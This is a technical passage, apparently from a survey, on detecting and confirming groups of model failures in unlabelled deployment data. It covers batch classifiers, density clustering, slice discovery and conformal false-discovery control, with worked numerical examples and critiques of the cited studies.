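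CWoLa hunting (short for "classification without labels") is a physics method that uses no simulation. As Das and colleagues describe it, the analyst picks one variable in which a new particle should form a narrow peak, such as the combined mass of two jets of particles. Collisions inside a window of that variable form the batch, and collisions just outside it serve as the reference data. A classifier then compares the two using other features. Gradual errors tend to affect both the batch and the reference data, so they partly cancel.

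The same design could work for a deployed model if a failure began at a known time or affected only some devices. Inputs from the preceding week, or from similar devices, would then make a better reference than the original training data. The method assumes that the new group is concentrated inside the window and that the other features don't change much across the window's edge for reasons unrelated to the new group. According to Das and colleagues, mild correlations do little harm, but stronger ones require a more elaborate model of the reference data.

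### Many features, most of them irrelevant

A classifier estimates the density ratio without measuring distances, so it can in principle ignore coordinates that don't help, but how well it does so depends on the classifier. *Back to the Roots* (Finke, Hein and colleagues, 2023) compared neural networks with boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees that each split the data on one feature at a time. The batch held about 120,000 ordinary collisions and 772 novel ones (0.6%), and the reference data came from exactly the same distribution as the ordinary collisions.

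They measured the gain in significance from keeping only the highest-scoring inputs, which is approximately

$$\frac{\text{share of novelties kept}}{\sqrt{\text{share of normal inputs kept}}}.$$

Keeping 30% of the novelties and 0.04% of the normal inputs, for example, gives a gain of 15. With four well-chosen features, the trees reached a gain of 15 and the neural network did somewhat worse. Adding five features of pure noise cut the network's maximum gain below 4, but the trees still did considerably better than chance with 50 noise features.

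The difference arises mainly because a batch with few novelties gives the classifier little to learn from. When Finke and colleagues trained both classifiers on correctly labelled examples of the four-feature data, the two did equally well. With unlabelled batches, most of the differences between the samples are due to chance, and each irrelevant feature adds more. Trees can avoid splitting on these features, but even they perform worse as more are added.

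Adding relevant features has the opposite effect. With 56 measurements of the collisions, the trees' maximum gain rose to about 40, and they needed less than half as many novelties to reach a gain of 15. Finke and colleagues also found that the gain hardly depended on batch size for a given ratio of novelties to the square root of the number of normal inputs. This agrees with the 1/√n rule for novelties that overlap normal data.

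Freytsis, Perelstein and San (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Irrelevant Features*, found a similar advantage when they estimated densities instead of training a classifier. Their tree-based density estimator performed better than normalizing flows and was more stable as the number of irrelevant features grew.

Das and colleagues extended the idea to far more features, up to about 1,000. They tested six kinds of simulated particle so that success would not depend on features suited to just one. Compared with the four standard features, the largest set reduced the initial signal needed for a 5σ discovery by a factor of about 2.5 on average. Training each classifier in an ensemble on a random subset of the features worked about as well and took much less time.

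These results show that a batch comparison can work even with a thousand coordinates. But physicists designed those features to describe the structure of collisions, and Das and colleagues centred the search window on the new particle's mass, which a real search would have to find by scanning. Below a minimum group size, the classifier also stops detecting any difference and the gain falls to 1, meaning no improvement.

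Decision trees may work less well on embeddings than on these measurements. A useful physical quantity often has its own column, while the feature that a group of failures shares may be a combination of hundreds of embedding coordinates. A tree that splits on one coordinate at a time then captures only a small part of the difference with each split. A linear classifier can combine the coordinates directly, but it cannot isolate a group in the middle of the normal data, so the choice of classifier again depends on what the unknown group looks like.

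## Turning flagged inputs into groups of failures

Detectors and batch comparisons produce lists of suspicious inputs. Of the 88 sensor readings that the density detector flagged in the earlier example, the 40 near 6 came from the worn part and the other 48 were false alarms. The usual procedure for finding such a group and checking whether it causes errors is:

1. Hold the flagged inputs in a buffer until there are enough to compare.
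2. Cluster the buffer.
3. Test whether each cluster is cohesive, meaning that its members lie close together, and whether it is separate from the reference data.
4. Inspect samples from the cluster and describe what they share.
5. Get correct answers for a sample, and measure how often the model fails.

The first three steps need no correct answers. Without the last one, a cluster is only a group of unusual inputs.

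### Buffers and tests for new classes

Research on data streams, in which new classes can appear at any time, has produced algorithms for the first three steps. An early one, OLINDDA (2007), groups incoming data with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. According to *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), it then separates drifted versions of normal groups from novel patterns.

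ECSMiner, which Masud, Gao and colleagues published in 2011, summarises the training data as many small balls. An input outside all of them goes into the buffer. The algorithm then compares two average distances for each buffered input x. D_buffer is the distance to its q nearest neighbours in the buffer, and D_known is the distance to its q nearest neighbours in the closest known class:

$$\text{q-NSC}(x)=\frac{D_{\text{known}}(x)-D_{\text{buffer}}(x)}{\max\{D_{\text{known}}(x),\,D_{\text{buffer}}(x)\}}.$$

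The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when x lies closer to other outliers than to known data. ECSMiner reports a new class when more than q buffered inputs have positive scores under every classifier in its ensemble.

We can apply this score to the 88 flagged readings, with q = 10 and 10,000 reference readings. A reading of 6 is about 0.01 from its buffered neighbours and 2.6 from the nearest reference readings, so it scores above 0.99. A false alarm at 2.24 is about 0.09 from its buffered neighbours but only 0.009 from its reference neighbours, so it scores −0.9. This result depends on having plenty of reference data; with only 200 reference readings, the same false alarm would score roughly 0.7, and each normal tail could be mistaken for a new class.

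MINAS, which de Faria, Carvalho and Gama published in 2016, clusters the buffered inputs, then tests each cluster as a whole. To pass, a cluster must have a minimum number of members, and its centre must be farther from the nearest known centre than the cluster's own spread. MINAS uses another distance threshold to decide whether the cluster extends a known class or counts as a novelty. Text-stream systems use similar buffers. The review *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (2023) describes a system that checks for both new classes and drift whenever its buffer fills.

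The main weakness of these methods is the rule for entering the buffer. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* warns that they fail when a change does not create a new region. Readings from the worn part that always returns a value near 1 never enter the buffer, however many there are, so finding that group requires a batch comparison.

Rare failures also take time to accumulate. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, its detector has a 5% false positive rate, and a fault produces five inputs a day. If the test requires more than 50 outliers from the fault, it needs at least 11 days of data, by which time the buffer also holds about 5,500 false alarms. If the buffer discarded inputs after a week, the test would never detect the fault.

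Users must also set thresholds without examples of the new class. *Adaptive Image Stream Classification via Convolutional Neural Network with Intrinsic Similarity Metrics* (2018) tries to reduce this dependence on user-set thresholds by evaluating the threshold online. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026) still uses ECSMiner as a baseline, in tests where new classes make up as little as 5% of the data. It also uses a one-class support vector machine with ν = 0.5, but outperforming that baseline is weak evidence for a method because this setting can exclude up to half of the normal training data.

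### DBSCAN, HDBSCAN and what they discard

K-means puts every buffered input into some cluster, including the false alarms. DBSCAN, which Ester, Kriegel and colleagues proposed in 1996, can leave some inputs unclustered. The user chooses a radius ε and a minimum count m. A point with at least m points within ε, including itself, is a core point. Core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster. Any other point joins a cluster if it lies within ε of one of its core points, and is otherwise labeled noise.

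With ε = 0.2 and m = 5, DBSCAN would typically find three clusters among the 88 flagged readings: the 40 faulty readings and most of each normal tail. It would discard a few extreme normal readings as noise. The two tails form clusters only because the detector's threshold cut them off from the rest of the normal data, so a cohesive cluster in the buffer is weak evidence of a new process until someone compares it with the reference data.

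A single radius can also miss or merge groups when their densities differ. Suppose a buffer holds two tight groups, one from 0 to 1 and one from 2 to 3, with readings spaced 0.1 apart, and a loose group from 10 to 30 with readings spaced 2 apart. No radius finds all three groups, because any radius below 2 discards the loose group and any radius of 1 or more merges the tight ones.

HDBSCAN, a hierarchical version that Campello, Moulavi and Sander introduced in 2013, considers every radius. It starts by replacing the distance between two points with

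$$d_{\text{reach}}(x,y)=\max\{\operatorname{core}(x),\,\operatorname{core}(y),\,\|x-y\|\},$$

where core(x) is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. This pushes isolated points farther from everything else. The algorithm then shrinks the radius and records when groups split and when points drop out. It ignores any fragment below a minimum cluster size. Each remaining group C gets a stability

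$$S(C)=\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon_x}-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_C}\right),$$

where ε_C is the radius at which C split from a larger group and ε_x is the radius at which x leaves C. HDBSCAN keeps a group whole unless the groups inside it have a higher total stability.

In the example, with k = 2 and a minimum size of 5, the two tight groups have a stability of 18.9 as one cluster and 178 as two, so HDBSCAN separates them. It also keeps the loose group, which never splits into smaller clusters, and so finds all three groups.

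HDBSCAN labels isolated points and any group below the minimum size as noise. If the minimum is 10, it can label eight identical failures as noise, although they may be the most serious in the buffer. The problems of distance in high dimensions also affect density clustering. On the panel of 1,000 sensors, inputs from a fault with a shift of 1.3 are hardly closer to one another than to normal inputs, so neither algorithm could separate them. People often reduce the dimension first with UMAP, which is designed to preserve neighbourhoods, but the reduction can create or hide gaps.

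### Measuring cohesion and separation

The silhouette is a common measure of how well a clustering separates its groups. For a point x, let a(x) be the mean distance to the other members of its cluster, and b(x) the mean distance to members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s(x)=\frac{b(x)-a(x)}{\max\{a(x),b(x)\}},$$

and the silhouette of the whole clustering is the average over all points. A value near 1 means that points lie much closer to their own cluster than to any other. Near 0 the clusters overlap, and negative values mean that points tend to lie closer to another cluster than to their own.

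Neither a high nor a low silhouette shows whether groups exist. Readings spread evenly from 0 to 1 have no groups, but splitting them at 0.5 gives a silhouette of about 0.63. Suppose instead that two kinds of input to the sensor panel have means 10 units apart and the usual spread of 1 in every coordinate. Someone who knew the right direction could separate them almost perfectly, but the silhouette is only 0.024, because two inputs of the same kind lie about 44.7 apart and two of different kinds about 45.8.

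Real streams often give low silhouette values. *OEBench* (2023) tested four stream-clustering algorithms on five real data sets, and even the one that did best on most of them had silhouettes mostly near zero. A jump in a cluster-quality index over time can reveal a new group, but this depends on the clustering algorithm. In *Online Cluster Validity Indices for Streaming Data* (2018), one algorithm did reasonably well on the first of three artificial data sets, failed completely on the second and partly succeeded on the third.

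A cluster can also be far from other clusters in the buffer but close to known data. *A Robust Framework for Classifying Evolving Document Streams in an Expert-Machine-Crowd Setting* (2016) measures separation from known data directly, by dividing the average distance within a new cluster by its average distance to documents in existing categories. A low ratio means that the cluster is both compact and new. The formula counts each document's zero distance to itself, which makes small clusters look more compact than they are. This halves the measured spread of a cluster of two, but lowers the spread of a cluster of 50 by only 2%. Removing outliers first gave more compact and more novel clusters.

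### Confirming that the model fails

A cohesive new cluster may contain inputs that the model handles correctly. Labelling a few random members is usually enough to find out. Suppose a model normally makes errors on 6% of inputs. If it gets five of ten random members wrong, chance is a poor explanation, because a group with the usual error rate would produce five or more errors in only about one in 6,600 such samples. Two or more errors would occur in about 12% of samples, so two errors are a reason to label more members but not enough to draw a conclusion. The sample should be random because the inputs nearest a cluster's centre may be unusually alike.

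Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a group deserves attention. For a group G,

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{errors in }G}{\text{all errors}},\qquad \text{error ratio}=\frac{\text{errors in }G}{\text{correct answers in }G}.$$

A broad group such as "complex problems" can have high coverage but a low error ratio, while a very narrow group can have low coverage and a high error ratio. When a deployed system's inputs have no labels, labeling a sample of the group is enough to estimate its error ratio. Estimating coverage also requires labeling a random sample of all inputs.

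Labels cost money, so it makes sense to label the inputs where errors are likely. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for finding confident mistakes with few labels. The method takes inputs that the model has confidently assigned to one class and divides them into groups with similar features and confidence. Each group has a short description, such as the presence of certain image patches. The method then chooses a group, draws a random member, and asks an oracle (a person or another source of correct answers) for the true label.

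The choice balances groups with many known errors against groups with few labels. Ignoring labelling costs and a correction for groups that are running out of members, the method picks the group i with the highest value of

$$\bar u_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_i}},$$

where ū is the share of errors found so far in the group, N_i the number of labels spent on it, and N the total number spent. Suppose group A has 6 errors in 10 labels and group B has 1 in 2. A's value is 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30 and B's is 0.50 + 1.58 = 2.08, so the next label goes to B, even though A has the higher observed error rate.

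One test used a classifier trained on black dogs and on cats of other colours. The classifier learned to use colour, and confidently classified white and brown dogs as cats. The method used many labels on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and few on white cats, which the classifier recognised correctly. With labels for 20% of the candidates, the method found errors more efficiently than random selection or selection by low confidence.

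The method also beat two rules that selected the images farthest from the training data, even though it used no training data. This is direct evidence against relying on distance alone to find failures. Plausibly, this is because a white dog shares its colour with many training cats, while the most distant images may be odd photographs that the classifier labels correctly.

The researchers knew which groups they had left out of the dog and cat training data, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover planted groups. The method also assumes that errors concentrate in parts of the feature space and that the available features can describe them. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that no search could do better than blind sampling if the second assumption fails.

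### Slice discovery starts with known errors

Most recent work on failure groups starts with a labelled test set, which makes the problem easier. Slice discovery uses the labels to find groups of inputs, or slices, on which a model does unusually badly. The inputs flagged by a novelty detector come without labels, so we can't tell which ones the model got wrong.

The best-known early methods for images are Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot, which date from 2021 and 2022. Domino fits a mixture of Gaussians to image embeddings, true labels and predictions together, then uses an embedding shared by images and text to describe each group. Spotlight searches a network's embedding space for compact regions with high average error. PlaneSpot reduces the embeddings to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence, and clusters the result.

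In a 2023 study by Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 15 people looked at slices from two such algorithms and wrote hypotheses about where an image model did badly. The algorithms helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but people had trouble turning a set of images into a correct hypothesis.

Stringham and colleagues examined the same problem for language models. They wanted to know why an earlier attempt to teach people about a model's weaknesses had not improved the accuracy of people working with it. To test whether the model's errors might simply not form groups, they sorted questions by existing labels, including 49 school standards for 4,900 maths problems. They counted a group as a failure pattern if it had at least one error for every two correct answers, an error ratio of 0.5 or more.

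On the maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which together covered 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. So even with complete labels and sensible categories, most errors on this test fell outside the qualifying groups, although other categories might have captured more of them.

Four automatic methods then tried to rediscover the known patterns from the errors. Another model, whose ratings agreed well with a human's, rated each match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect):

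| Method | GPT-4o, maths | GPT-3.5-turbo, maths | GPT-3.5-turbo, health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give all the errors to a language model | 3.00 | 3.67 | 3.50 |
| Ask a language model to contrast errors with correct answers | 2.67 | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| Cluster embeddings, then describe and refine each region | 3.00 | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| Join neighbouring clusters that contain errors | not reported | 3.00 | 1.67 |

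A score of 4 generally meant that the description was detailed enough to teach, while a score of 3 often meant that it omitted something important. The simplest method did best in these cases. The clustering methods had access to the correct answers, and the groups they were meant to find existed, yet their descriptions were often incomplete. A method without error labels would have less information.

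### Errors that a search generates

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of failures that nobody has named in advance. Its program writes new questions for a target model, using web search and Python to establish the correct answers. Some questions explore new topics, and others are small variations on a question the model has already failed. A separate model judges the answers, and only verified errors are clustered.

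Clustering the questions alone would mostly recover topics, so a language model also describes what went wrong in each answer. The program embeds each question together with this description and clusters the embeddings with HDBSCAN. A language model then names each group using typical failures from its centre, failures from its edge, and similar questions that the target model answered correctly. Including the correctly answered questions helps prevent descriptions that are too broad.

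With 500 generated questions per model, the search produced 11 groups averaging about 14 failures each for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 19 groups averaging about 13 each for Llama 3.1 8B. HDBSCAN discarded many of the verified failures as noise, so they belonged to no group. The share discarded ranged from 31.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Five human reviewers tested the groups' coherence. They saw four failures from one group and one from another, and had to pick the odd one out. They succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that the groups were recognisable, but weaker evidence that their members failed for a shared reason, because reviewers could often have picked out the different failure by its topic. The search also creates similar questions whenever it varies a known failure, so some groups may reflect how it generated its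 questions.

Huang and colleagues tested five values for each of two HDBSCAN settings. Pairs of failures that shared a group under at least one combination of settings did so under 55% to 82% of the combinations on average, depending on the model. They call this high stability, but it means that a good part of the membership depends on the settings, even if the centres of the main groups persist.

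They also found that models with more errors had more groups, with a correlation of 0.864. They interpret the number of groups as a measure of how varied a model's failures are. But a model with more errors will have more groups that reach HDBSCAN's minimum size, even if its failures are no more varied. Comparing equal numbers of failures from each model would help separate the two explanations.

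### A silhouette of 0.119

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks by which models fail them. Saban ran 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks on 18 language models and kept the 1,253 on which at least one of four leading models failed. He represented each task by a vector of 18 results, one per model, and a text embedding with a much smaller weight. He then reduced these to 30 dimensions with UMAP and clustered the tasks with HDBSCAN. The final clustering has 25 groups, leaves out 3.0% of the tasks as noise, and has a silhouette score of 0.119.

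If every task had the same silhouette, a value of 0.119 would mean that each task was on average about 12% closer to its own group than to the nearest other group. The groups therefore overlap considerably. Because 0.119 is an average, it could also reflect a mix of a few tight groups and many loose ones. It doesn't show that the tasks in a group share a cause, and a low value alone doesn't rule out a shared cause, as the sensor panel showed.

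Saban defends the figure with a permutation test that kept the group assignments fixed and shuffled each model's results among the tasks. This preserves the model's overall pass rate but breaks the link between its failures and those of other models. In 1,000 shuffles, the silhouette averaged −0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.011. In this run, a repeat of the clustering that produced 23 groups, the real data gave 0.140, far above every shuffled value.

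The test shows that the pass rates alone don't explain the silhouette under these assignments. But it compares data that the algorithm had clustered with shuffled data that it had not. Evenly spread sensor readings, which contain no groups, would pass the same test. Split at 0.5, they have a silhouette of 0.63, which falls to about 0 when the readings are shuffled and the assignments are kept. A fair comparison would cluster each shuffled data set again. Saban avoided this because 1,000 repetitions would have taken too much computation, but 19 would be enough for a test at the 5% level.

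Missing results cause another problem. Twelve of the models had no results on three of the benchmarks, so Saban filled each gap with that model's average. About half of the tasks come from those benchmarks, and each has the same twelve filled-in values. These tasks resemble one another whether or not they share a failure, and the shuffling destroys that resemblance too. The way of filling the gaps also changes the result a great deal:

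| Missing results replaced by | Silhouette | Groups | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's average | 0.119 | 25 | 3.0% |
| Zero | 0.774 | 10 | 0.9% |
| One half | 0.680 | 14 | 1.0% |
| The task's average | 0.775 | 10 | 0.9% |
| Nothing | 0.562 | 13 | 1.0% |

Saban writes that filling the gaps substantially improves the clustering, but his chosen method has the lowest silhouette in the comparison. Higher silhouettes are not necessarily better, because identical filler can create tight groups. He reports a silhouette of 0.92 for a second collection of 363 conversations, tested on five models. Five pass-or-fail results allow only 32 patterns, so many conversations have identical vectors and a high silhouette is almost guaranteed. Saban cautions against comparing silhouettes between collections.

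The errors also need checking. All four leading models supposedly failed 453 of 500 tasks from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. On HumanEval, another set of Python problems, at least one of them failed on only 29 of 164 tasks. In a group about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the tasks, while the older Llama 3 70B failed 7%. Faulty prompts or scoring seem more likely than a real weakness.

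Saban found similar faults elsewhere in his data. In one family of simulated attacks, an automatic judge reported success in 73% to 100% of runs, but the test environment recorded no network commands because the models had only described the attack. The runs formed a coherent group, but their shared cause was the judge's error.

The groups were still useful for choosing tests. When Saban rebuilt them without one model, 50 tasks spread across the groups recovered the ranking of that model's weaknesses with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.34 for random tasks and 0.64 for tasks balanced by benchmark. With 100 tasks, balancing by benchmark did slightly better than spreading tasks across the groups. The ranking is of the same groups used to choose the tasks, so this shows that the groups can predict results for another model, but not that each group has a single cause.

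### Grouping first and checking errors afterwards

Parupudi (2025), in *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models*, comes closer to the situation of a novelty detector. He had GPT-3.5-turbo solve 1,000 school maths problems step by step and clustered every sentence of its reasoning with HDBSCAN, without using the correct answers. He used the answers only afterwards, to calculate the share of each cluster's sentences that came from correct solutions. The average was about 85%, but the share was 0% for a cluster on counting combinations with restrictions and 27.3% for one on simplifying equations.

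Each cluster contains only 11 sentences, and several sentences can come from one problem. If all 11 in the first cluster came from a single wrong solution, the 0% would reflect just one error, and errors occur on 15% of problems overall. Parupudi's significance test treats the sentences as independent. There are also at least 173 clusters, judging by their numbering, so testing each at the 5% level could produce up to about nine false findings, and he reports no correction for multiple tests. Counting each problem once and checking the suspected weaknesses on new problems would make the evidence much stronger.

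The studies differ in whether they use error labels to form the groups, and in who knew about the groups beforehand:

| Study or method | Error labels used to form groups | Source of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| ECSMiner and MINAS | No | In tests, classes that the researchers already know |
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | No, but labels guide the search across them | In the dog and cat test, groups missing from training by design |
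| Stringham and colleagues | Yes | Existing subject labels and school standards |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Nobody specified them |
| Saban | Yes | Nobody specified them |
| Parupudi | No, only to rate them afterwards | Nobody specified them |

Only Parupudi grouped unlabelled data without anyone specifying the groups in advance, but he did not compare the sentences with a reference sample or look for novelties. None of these studies starts with unlabelled inputs flagged by a novelty detector and ends with a confirmed group of failures that nobody had specified in advance.

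### Coherence depends on the embedding, the cluster size and the reviewer

The best groupings for language models use information that a novelty detector lacks. Huang and colleagues need the correct answer to describe an error, and Saban needs graded results from many models. When Saban grouped tasks by text embeddings alone, HDBSCAN discarded 45.2% of the tasks, and 40% of the groups included more than one benchmark. With pass-or-fail results alone, those figures were 20.3% and 81.2%. A detector that groups flagged inputs by their embeddings is therefore likely to group them by topic or visual style. Adding the model's confidence, as Lakkaraju and colleagues did, may help without requiring labels.

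Large groups tend to be easier to find but harder to describe. To check an earlier version of his groups, Saban had a second language model judge whether sampled tasks matched the names the first model had given their groups. Overall, 54.7% matched, compared with 93.3% in groups about arithmetic and 30% in the parts of one very large group. Small groups are often easier to name but provide less evidence of a high error rate. A practical approach is to split a large group until each part's description fits most of a random sample from it, then collect more inputs that match the description before estimating the error rate.

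Reviewers can also agree on a group's name but disagree about the type of failure. Saban's two models chose the same type for 73.3% of the groups, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.25. Most of the disagreement was about whether a failure came from missing knowledge or bad reasoning. Engineers would fix these two problems differently, so the distinction matters even when reviewers agree that the inputs belong together.

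A description should also help someone recognise new cases. Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people descriptions of a language model's strengths and weaknesses, then asked them to predict when it would fail. Eighteen improved, although they saw the same questions before and after the lesson. But their accuracy fell from 50% to 8% on machine-learning questions and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions that did not fit. One can test a description by giving it to someone who hasn't seen the group, having them sort fresh inputs with it, and measuring the model's error rate on the inputs they select.

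## Setting thresholds and testing the detector

People have to check inputs to confirm a group of failures, and their time is limited. The threshold affects how much of that time they spend on false alarms, but the amount also depends heavily on how rare the novelties are.

### Two hundred novelties in a million inputs

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 200 are novel, and its detector catches 80% of the novel inputs at a 5% false positive rate. The detector flags 160 novel inputs and 49,990 normal ones, or 50,150 in total, so about one flagged input in 313 is novel. At a minute each, checking them all would take one person more than 100 eight-hour days.

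The AUROC can hide this. If normal and novel scores both follow Gaussians with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of 0.96. The AUROC compares a random novelty with a random normal input, so it does not depend on the share of novelties, as Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. If half the inputs were novel, the AUROC would still be 0.96, but 94% of the alarms would be correct.

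The AUROC also averages over all false positive rates, but reviewers only have time to handle the lowest ones. Another detector might rank 184 of the novelties above every normal input and rank the other 16 at random. Its AUROC would also be 0.96, but all of its 184 highest-scoring inputs would be novelties, compared with about 27 of the Gaussian detector's. The number of novelties among the inputs that reviewers have time to check is therefore a more useful measure.

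### From scores to p-values

A conformal p-value shows how extreme an input's score is compared with scores of normal inputs that the detector has not seen. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use this procedure:

1. Split the clean reference data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit any detector to the training set.
3. Score the n calibration inputs and the new input x.
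4. Count the calibration inputs that score at least as high as x, and compute

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{\text{calibration scores}\ \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

If four of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as a new input, the new input's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A new normal input is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it gets a p-value this low 0.5% of the time. This holds no matter how poor the detector is, but a poor detector also gives novel inputs ordinary p-values.

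Flagging every p-value up to 0.005 would still raise about 5,000 false alarms in a million inputs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false alarms among the flagged inputs. It works as follows:

1. Choose a target rate α and sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
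3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

Suppose the four smallest of ten p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.035 and 0.038, and the rest exceed 0.2. With α = 0.1, the first four limits αk/m are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The third p-value exceeds its limit but the fourth is below its own, so the procedure flags all four. The limits take this form because a cut-off of αk/m flags at most αk normal inputs on average, which is a share α of the k flagged inputs.

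The p-values are dependent because they all use the same calibration set. If that set contains few high scores, all the new inputs get lower p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate under this kind of dependence. But the dependence invalidates Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values into one test of a whole batch. With three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a Fisher test designed for a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 20.5% chance. The formula behind that figure gives about 34% for a million new inputs and 62,500 calibration inputs. A corrected critical value solves the problem.

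### Rare novelties need large calibration sets

For 160 discoveries among a million inputs at a 10% false discovery rate, the cut-off is

$$\frac{0.1\times160}{1{,}000{,}000}=1.6\times10^{-5}.$$

With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n+1), so reaching this cut-off takes about 62,500 calibration inputs. With 10,000, the procedure would flag either at least 1,000 inputs or none.

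Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, give the general rule that the calibration set should exceed m/(αM), where M is the number of discoveries one can safely expect. If that number is one, the calibration set needs more than ten million inputs. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) applies the rule to a simulation with ten novelties and gets a minimum of about 200.

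Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee any discoveries. With 62,500 calibration inputs, all 160 flagged inputs must score higher than every calibration input. With the Gaussian detector that has an AUROC of 0.96, only about nine novelties and 16 normal inputs would score that high, so the procedure would usually flag nothing. More calibration data would not help. To make 160 discoveries with only 16 false alarms, a detector with Gaussian scores would need an AUROC of about 0.9996.

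The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a team usually has just one. With 62,500 calibration inputs and a cut-off at the highest calibration score, an average of 16 in a million normal inputs score above the cut-off. For about 14% of calibration sets, the expected number is more than 32. With 625,000 calibration inputs and a cut-off at the tenth-highest score, the average is the same, but only 0.5% of calibration sets have an expected number above 32. Bates and colleagues also construct adjusted p-values that are valid for the particular calibration set with a probability the user chooses, though the adjustment can reduce the number of novelties found.

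### Learning the score from the batch

Bates and colleagues compute scores from clean data alone, so their detector cannot learn what the current novelties look like. AdaDetect, the method of Marandon and colleagues, adds false discovery control to the idea of classifying a batch against reference data:

1. Split the reference data into two parts.
2. Mix the second part with the new inputs.
3. Train a classifier to tell the first part from this mixture, and use its probability of "mixture" as the score.
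4. Compute each new input's p-value from the scores of the reference inputs in the mixture.
5. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

The classifier has no information about which inputs in the mixture are reference data, so it treats them exactly like new normal inputs. This keeps the comparison fair even though the classifier trained on both. In one demonstration, the reference data are handwritten 4s and the new inputs contain both 4s and 9s. The classifier can learn how a 9 differs from a 4 without any labelled 9s.

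A poor classifier finds fewer novelties, but the guarantee still holds. Marandon and colleagues contrast this with methods that estimate the densities of normal and novel data, which can exceed their target rate when a moderately high dimension makes the estimates inaccurate. The loss used to train the classifier also affects detection. In the ideal case, a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities, ranks inputs by the optimal density ratio. Even in the ideal case, one trained with the hinge loss of support vector machines gives only a yes-or-no answer, which loses most of the ranking.

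In the example of a million inputs, the mixture would contain 200 novelties among 1,062,500 inputs, or 0.02%. Classifiers in the particle-physics tests stopped detecting groups below a minimum size, and AdaDetect could fail in the same way. Its guarantee would still hold, because a procedure that flags nothing has a false discovery rate of zero.

### Drift breaks the guarantee

Conformal p-values assume exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new normal inputs is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption, and so do some correlated data, such as readings that all share one random offset. Drift, a change in the distribution over time, violates it.

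Strict thresholds are especially sensitive to drift. If the spread of a sensor's normal readings grows by 10%, the false positive rate at the usual threshold of ±1.96 rises from 5% to 7.5%. At ±4.31 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵), false alarms rise from 16 to about 88 per million readings, and each one looks like strong evidence of a novelty.

Recalibrating on recent inputs can restore exchangeability, but it may add novelties to the calibration set. If 200 inputs per million are novel, a new calibration sample of 62,500 contains 12 or 13 of them. Even if the detector ranks every novelty above every normal input, a typical novelty gets a p-value of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, because half the calibration novelties score higher. At that p-value, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would usually flag nothing. One remedy is to check the highest-scoring calibration inputs by hand and remove only confirmed novelties.

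*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a way to watch for drift as inputs arrive. It compares each input with those observed so far to obtain a p-value. Without drift, these p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The method starts with one unit of money and bets that the p-values will depart from this pattern, so its total grows if they do. Without drift, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026) addresses the next step, finding the inputs that the drift affects.

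Neither method can tell harmless drift from a new kind of failure, and batch comparisons cannot either. A conformal test can also miss a problem that the reference and new data share. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* gives the example of a model that misdescribes both samples in the same way, so the samples remain exchangeable.

A single calibration set can also suit some inputs badly. A bright photograph taken at midnight is odd, but its p-value may look normal if the calibration set includes bright photographs taken at noon. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, address such novelties, which lie in the relationship between variables, by localising p-values to similar cases. They prove that their procedure controls the false discovery rate in finite samples.

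### What a guarantee of detection requires

Conformal methods limit false alarms without assuming anything about the novelties, but guaranteeing that a detector catches novelties does require assumptions about them. *GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any distribution of normal data, some distribution of novelties makes the detector no better than guessing.

In a 2022 conference paper, which the 2024 paper extends, Fang and colleagues call OOD detection "learnable" if some algorithm, given enough reference data, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error for every permitted combination of normal data and novelties. This is generally impossible if the permitted combinations include ones where novelties overlap normal data. For example, the reference data are the same whether the sensor fault adds 2 to every reading or subtracts 2. The algorithm must therefore choose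 the same rule for both faults, however much reference data it has, and no single rule is best for both.

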